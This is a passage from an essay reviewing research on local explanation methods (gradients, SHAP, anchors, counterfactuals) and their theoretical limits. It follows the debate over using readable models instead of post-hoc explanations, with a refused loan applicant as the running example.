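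If the model may also output probabilities, many models fit the same values, including the one that adds 0.25 for each feature. The explanation is still informative, because it rules out any model that gives different outputs to someone with only a stable job and someone with only low debt. But the applicant can no longer tell whether a stable job alone would help. Günther and colleagues therefore describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

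Faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation informative. An explanation that repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful, but it rules out no models that the output hadn't already ruled out. The gradient of a decision tree is nearly as uninformative. A tree's output is flat between its cutoffs, so the gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient rules out trees with a cutoff at exactly the applicant's values, but moving that cutoff slightly could leave the predictions for everyone in the sample unchanged.

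The table shows their main results for tabular data with continuous features. An explanation is "uninformative" here if it rules out no predictions on a random sample of any finite size.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | Functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the slope changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
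| SHAP (interventional) | Trees of any depth; additive models whose terms are such trees | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees with a known maximum depth; functions with a known limit on steepness, if the explanation includes the model's score at the counterfactual |
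| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

The proof for gradients resembles the ripple example. A random sample almost never includes a point at exactly $x_0$, so a small enough ball around $x_0$ contains none of the sample. Changing the function only inside that ball can give it any slope at $x_0$ without changing any prediction on the sample. A limit on how fast the slope can change prevents this, because the slope then has to stay similar over some distance.

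SHAP values depend on much more of the model, namely its average output and its outputs for all cases that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. But when features are continuous, probably nobody in a random sample exactly matches the applicant on any feature. A deep enough tree can put each sampled person in a tiny box of their own, away from the cases that determine the SHAP values, and give that box any output. A tree with a maximum depth of 3 has at most eight boxes, so it can't do this for a large sample.

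The result for additive models is surprising, because interventional SHAP correctly recovers their terms. But it recovers each term's value only at the applicant's own input. Suppose an income of £30,000 gets a score of −0.2. If the income term is a tree of unlimited depth, the score at £30,100 could be almost anything.

Correlation can make SHAP uninformative even for very simple models. Günther and colleagues proved this for functions that average zero and are constant on each cell of a grid, when two features in the data are always equal, as in the town example. Changing the model's outputs for cases that never occur can then produce any SHAP values without changing the prediction for any real person.

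### Why collecting more explanations does not help

Günther and colleagues proved that the negative results in the table still hold for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors the proof requires that the rules do not overlap. A flexible model can match each explanation within a region as small as necessary and still make any predictions elsewhere. People often average SHAP values over many cases to describe a whole model, but for these classes of models the underlying explanations don't guarantee anything about new cases.

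Perfect anchors and truly nearest counterfactuals avoid this problem because each describes the model's decisions across a whole region. If an anchor has a precision of exactly 1, everyone who satisfies its rule gets the same decision. If a counterfactual is the nearest approved point, the model refuses everyone closer to the applicant than that point. For the applicant with one year in the job and £10,000 in savings, the nearest approved point was at 3.1 years and £10,700. That is about 2.2 units away, so the lender would refuse any application closer than that.

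Such guarantees are hard to get for complex models. Anchor software estimates precision by sampling, so even a rule that holds in 1,000 random cases could still, at 95% confidence, fail for up to 0.3% of the people it covers. Counterfactual searches may miss the nearest point that changes the model's output.

### Are trained models as bad as the worst case?

One objection is that the theorems concern what some model in a class could do, whereas people use trained models. The anchor result shows how much this can matter. Suppose an anchor predicts "refuse" with a precision of 0.97. If ten people are chosen at random from those who satisfy its rule, the chance that the model approves all ten is $0.03^{10}$, less than one in a quadrillion. Yet the anchor is uninformative by the theorem's definition, because for any ten people, some model with the same anchor approves them all.

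In the theorem, the sample comes first and the model is then chosen to fit it, whereas a lender's model exists before anyone draws a sample. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty, and they leave arguments from high probability to future work. Until somebody does that work, it would be wrong to conclude that a precise anchor gives people no evidence about similar applicants. This defense doesn't directly apply to SHAP explanations, because they don't include a success rate for a region.

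Another objection is that every real tree has some maximum depth. In this framework a depth limit helps only readers who know about it, so a lender could make its SHAP explanations informative by disclosing the depth. But a tree of depth 20 can have over a million boxes, so knowing the depth may rule out very little about a few hundred other applicants. The label "informative" therefore doesn't show how much a reader learns, and Günther and colleagues say measuring this is a natural next step. The table's results can err in either direction, overstating an explanation's value if positive or understating it if negative.

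Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are the best reply to the objection that explanation methods fail only on contrived models, since their networks were trained on datasets in the ordinary way. The credit models discussed earlier are further evidence against the objection, because SHAP often named only features that could not change the decision on their own. Both findings apply to readers who want to know what changing a feature would do, and they don't show that the same methods fail for every other purpose.

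Another limit doesn't depend on contrived functions. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (Hullman, 2023) describes a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg about extending Shapley values to score combinations of features as well as single ones. The extended values represent a model exactly if they include combinations as large as the largest group of interacting features. With 20 features, there are 20 single scores, 190 for pairs and 1,140 for groups of three, and including every possible combination takes more than a million scores in total. Nobody could read a complete account that long, and ordinary SHAP values compress it into 20 numbers.

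### Can a heuristic do without guarantees?

In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar objects to what he calls "explainability perfectionism". He argues that a scenario in which SHAP misleads someone doesn't show that it does more harm than good overall, just as the electric shock he once got from a toaster doesn't show that toasters aren't worth having. In his experience, different methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model. He admits that this is anecdotal, and that measuring the net effect would require a representative sample of all the ways people use these methods.

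Hullman considers a related defense, that explanations are worthwhile if they lead people to better decisions, even if they mean little, but thinks this is a weak basis for a research program. Researchers can at least test the defense for a particular task, as the experiment with Siemens factory workers showed.

Günther and colleagues also accept local explanations as useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may not be serious. The heatmap that exposed the horse classifier didn't need to be guaranteed correct, because the experiment with the pasted tag showed that the classifier relied on the tag. But a loan applicant who can't experiment on the lender's model has only the explanation to rely on.

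For such readers, the theorem applies even if the provider is honest and the software computes every value exactly. A better display can't help, since it can't add information the explanation lacks. Günther and colleagues have not extended these results to images or text.

### Adding facts about the model

Their remedy is to send the explanation together with facts about the model's complexity or stability. For a gradient, the useful fact is a limit $\beta$ on how fast the slope can change. If the slope for one feature is $s$ and the feature rises by $h$, the output changes by an amount between

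$$sh - \tfrac12\beta h^2 \quad\text{and}\quad sh + \tfrac12\beta h^2$$

With a slope of 2 and a limit $\beta$ of 1, raising the feature by 0.5 is guaranteed to raise the output by between 0.875 and 1.125, and any increase smaller than 4 is guaranteed to raise it by some amount. In the ripple example, the slope at zero is 11 but $\beta$ is 10,000, so the guarantee covers only increases smaller than 0.0022. Someone given both the slope and $\beta$ would know not to rely on the slope for any practical decision.

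Günther and colleagues proved that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. The limit doesn't have to hold for the whole model. Their result applies even to the class of all smooth functions with limited steepness, for which a gradient alone is uninformative.

Someone still has to establish these numbers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's search for the largest change in an explanation can miss the worst case, so it can show that an explanation is unstable but can't certify that it is stable. That requires a proof covering every point within the radius. A customer would also have to trust the lender's figure or have someone independent check it.

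Von Luxburg is scheduled to give an invited talk in Paris on 9 December about what these results mean for the EU's AI Act, according to the program of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026). The abstract says that explanations that satisfy legal requirements should be reliable as well as plausible, and that the results cast doubt on using post-hoc explanations for complex models in a legal context. It suggests adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to explanations. For the lender with the points system, one such interpretation might be that anyone with at least one year in the job and £17,000 in savings qualifies. Like a perfect anchor, this statement covers a whole region, and the lender could prove it from the model's weights before sending it to the applicant.

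## Should local explanations be abandoned, defended or used more narrowly?

Researchers can accept all this evidence and still disagree about what a lender or a hospital should do. Some want readable models instead of explanations wherever the stakes are high. Others defend explanations as useful simplifications, and still others would keep them only for the questions they can answer.

### The case for giving them up

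*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument against explaining complex models. If an explanation matched everything a model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation of a complex model must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and readers can't tell which cases those are.

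This argument works well against a simple model that stands in for a complex one, as LIME's does. It works less well against a true statement about part of a model, because a short explanation of a complex model can be true even though it has to leave things out. For the lender who requires a stable job and low debt, the anchor "no stable job" always leads to refusal, though it covers only half of applicants and doesn't describe the whole model.

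Rudin's other objections are more practical. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. They would see the omission at once in a readable model, whereas an explanation gives people a second model to troubleshoot.

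In medicine, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that current methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias when a clinician is deciding about one patient. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) warned against requiring post-hoc explanations at all. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, finds that such methods are unstable, match the model poorly and lack clinical validation. But Ghassemi does recommend using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi.

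### Are readable models accurate enough?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. The claim mainly concerns tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests. Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally once analysts have prepared such data well.

One example is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. But by Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably read it if its owner published it. So although the comparison shows that courts don't need a secret tool, it doesn't show that complex models have no advantage.

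Credit scoring provides better evidence. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a complex model of loan default and then explain it. Readable models predicted default just as well, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with an additive model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained more from interpreting the results and correcting the data than from changing algorithms.

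An algorithm can search for a good short model directly, by minimizing

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, each extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Five rules with an error of 30% score 0.35 and three rules with an error of 31% score 0.34, so the search would choose the three rules. Such searches can be extremely slow, but the program that produced the arrest rules found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

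Rudin also argues that model multiplicity makes accurate readable models likely in many fields, because a large, varied set of equally accurate models probably includes a readable one. This is plausible but not guaranteed, so someone still has to find such a model and test it. Rudin's evidence on tabular data dates from 2019 or earlier, so it can't show how readable models compare with newer methods.

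For images, Rudin points to networks with a final layer of *prototypes*, parts of training images that represent each class. The network might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These similarities determine the answer, so they are not a post-hoc explanation, but the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, remain unreadable. Early versions were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. *SIDE* (2025) reports high performance for a successor on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. However, the model's training is complicated, and the paper warns that such models can still produce misleading explanations.

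Systems that write text have no comparable alternative. A points score can sort messages into spam and not spam, but it can't write an essay or a computer program. Developers of large language models therefore have to choose between partial explanations and none.

Many people in medicine still take the trade-off for granted. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of heart-care professionals, describes strong performance as typically coming at the expense of transparency. Rudin proposes two rules that would test this belief. One would ban a complex model from certain high-stakes uses whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The other would only require companies that introduce complex models to report how accurate readable ones are. Even this weaker rule would produce many of the accuracy comparisons that the debate lacks.

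### Explanations as idealizations

Defenders reply that an account can be false in its details and still help people understand something. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its particles never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the result. Philosophers of science call such a deliberate falsehood an *idealization*. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) recounts Fleisher's 2022 argument that methods like LIME idealize a model in the same way, by simplifying it, picking out the features that make a difference, and isolating one causal pattern among many.

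Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. The assumption put too much of the blame on farms and was later dropped. Unlike the gas law, which distorts only what makes no difference to the answer, the Dutch model distorted what people wanted to know.

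This suggests testing an explanation by removing the features it treats as unimportant and checking that the model's decision stays the same. For applicant (0,1), who has low debt but no stable job, an explanation that names only the missing job passes, because the lender would refuse the applicant whatever the debt. SHAP fails the test on Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature function, where it gives the deciding feature a score of zero.

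Sullivan points out that Fleisher defended what local explanation methods aim to do without checking whether they succeed. Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals often fail as idealizations. One reason is that researchers have built models for which LIME and SHAP hide the most important feature.

The purpose of an explanation also affects which distortions are harmless. An explanation of how a model computes its score can leave out the effect of salary on savings if the model treats them as separate inputs. But advice that leaves out this effect may greatly overstate the raise an applicant needs, as in Karimi and colleagues' example.

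Critics can accept the comparison with science and still object to how organizations use explanations. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure and have other equations for those conditions. A refused loan applicant doesn't know where an explanation stops being accurate, and often the lender doesn't either. Günther and colleagues propose sending a gradient together with a limit on curvature, which would supply this information, and without something like it the analogy with the gas law is weak.

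Explanations can also deceive unintentionally. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces deceptive explanations to technical limits, readers' biases and organizations' priorities, as well as to bad intent. In a user study, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed that explanations can deceive even when they follow recommended practice.

As a remedy, Sullivan suggests using LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together, much as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Someone would have to work out how to combine conflicting results, and several explanations at once could overload ordinary readers. Sullivan therefore thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

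### Judging explanations by their results

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) notes that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments. Hatherley and colleagues think explanations are worthwhile if they improve decisions, and cite Senoner and colleagues' finding that heatmaps made radiologists more accurate. They attribute the gain partly to experts overruling more of the AI's mistakes, but the study found this only among factory workers, not radiologists. Hatherley and colleagues also cite Wang and Yin (2021), in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input did.

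A footnote in their paper shows where the comparison with human explanations fails. A manager might reject a proposal out of fear for their own role but blame the budget. The budget may be a good reason, but finding more money won't change the manager's mind. A borrower faces the same problem if the lender explains a refusal with a sensible reason that the model didn't use.

To reduce over-reliance, Hatherley and colleagues suggest that clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's, and that explanations come with information about how developers built the system and how reliable it is. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) likewise defends the field after reviewing its critics. But these defenses are modest, and Hatherley concludes in *Data over dialogue* (2025) that post-hoc methods can't currently overcome the opacity of medical AI.

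### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, propose treating an explanation as a statistic. Just as an average reduces a dataset to one number, SHAP reduces a model, a population and an applicant to one number per feature. Rudin had similarly suggested that "summary statistics" would be a less misleading name than "explanations".

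On this view, a statistic is useful only if it has an *interpretation*, meaning a clear connection to a question people ask. Counterfactuals have one because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction. Feature attributions are supposed to show which features are important, but different methods give different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

This shows that "importance" has no agreed meaning, but an individual attribution, such as the gradient, can still have a precise one. A uniqueness proof can help establish an interpretation, but SHAP's is not enough to do so, for the reasons Sundararajan and Najmi gave.

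Even a statistic with a clear interpretation is easy to misread. A p-value of 0.03 means that, if there were no real effect, data at least as extreme as those observed would occur 3% of the time, but scientists often take it to mean that there is a 3% chance of no real effect. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg therefore expect explanations to help mainly experts, though they think anyone can understand a counterfactual. They also doubt that benchmarks can show what an explanation means, just as nobody would choose between the mean and the median by benchmarking them on sample datasets.

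Auditors should use a direct measure where one exists. To find out whether a lender treats men and women differently, they should compare approval and error rates, not look for gender on SHAP charts. This also applies to readable models. An additive model's plots show how a prediction changes with each feature, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use.

They complain that papers on new methods often stress that explainability is important but never state which question the method answers. They cite a 2023 critique by Freiesleben and König to argue that researchers don't agree on the field's basic terms and that no single method can answer every question.

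### Starting from the task

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) shows why the question should come first. It reanalyzes two experiments in which people had an AI's help. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, explanations gave them useful information and reliably improved their decisions. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews were positive, and explanations added little to what they could already work out. Researchers could have predicted this before running the experiment. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack. In an editorial on healthcare, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) similarly ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, patient or organization to understand and do.

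Researchers who still need an attribution can at least report how they computed it. Sarpong and Commey organize their survey around five choices: how to represent a missing feature, what to compare the input with, which path to take between the two, how to generate variations, and what quantity to pass back through a network. Readers could use a checklist based on these choices to see whether a lender compared the applicant with the whole population or with approved applicants, but the checklist would not show whether that comparison is the right one for their question.

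### One refused loan

Suppose a lender with a complex model refuses an applicant who has one year in the job and £10,000 in savings.

Rudin would have the lender try a readable model before refusing anyone. If the points system from the earlier examples predicts repayment as well as the complex model, the lender should use it. The applicant would then learn that they have 13 points and need 20. They could check both entries and work out every way to qualify. If the points system is less accurate, Rudin's stricter rule would allow the complex model, while the weaker rule would require the lender to disclose the difference in accuracy.

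By Sullivan's standard, the lender could keep the complex model and send a simplified explanation, such as "too little time in your job". First it would have to vary the features the explanation omits and confirm that the model still rejects the application. The lender would also have to make clear that the explanation is simplified and describes the decision rather than giving advice.

A lender that starts from the task would first decide what the letter is for. To help the applicant qualify next time, the lender can run the model on changed applications and report a realistic one that would be approved. If the letter is meant to reveal errors, the applicant needs to see the data. To check for discrimination, the lender can compare outcomes across groups and rerun the application with a different race or gender. Only the lender's analysts would see SHAP charts, which would state the comparison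 group.

### Where the positions part

None of these positions supports sending the applicant a SHAP chart on its own. They differ more over who has to justify the model. Rudin thinks a company should have to show that it needs a complex model, whereas defenders of explanations generally start with the complex model and ask how to make it more useful. Evidence can establish how much less accurate a readable model would be for a particular task, but not how much accuracy is worth giving up for readability. If a points system makes one more mistake per hundred applicants, a lender with 10,000 applicants makes 100 more wrong decisions. The lender has to weigh those against the errors that applicants and staff would catch because they can read the model.

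Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg also disagree with Rudin about debugging. They think explanations may help experts work out why a model is unfair, while Rudin worries about having to troubleshoot two models, the original and the explanation. But Rudin accepts that even an explanation would have revealed that a network relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays.

The hardest disagreement is over whether better decisions on average can make up for a wrong explanation in a particular case. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a dilemma between faithful explanations that nobody can use and usable ones that are only loosely connected to the model. A hospital might reasonably choose usable explanations if its radiologists then make fewer mistakes, because patients benefit even when some heatmaps are wrong. But someone refused a loan gets only one explanation,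 and if it is wrong, they may spend a year fixing the wrong thing, however accurate the lender's explanations to other applicants are.
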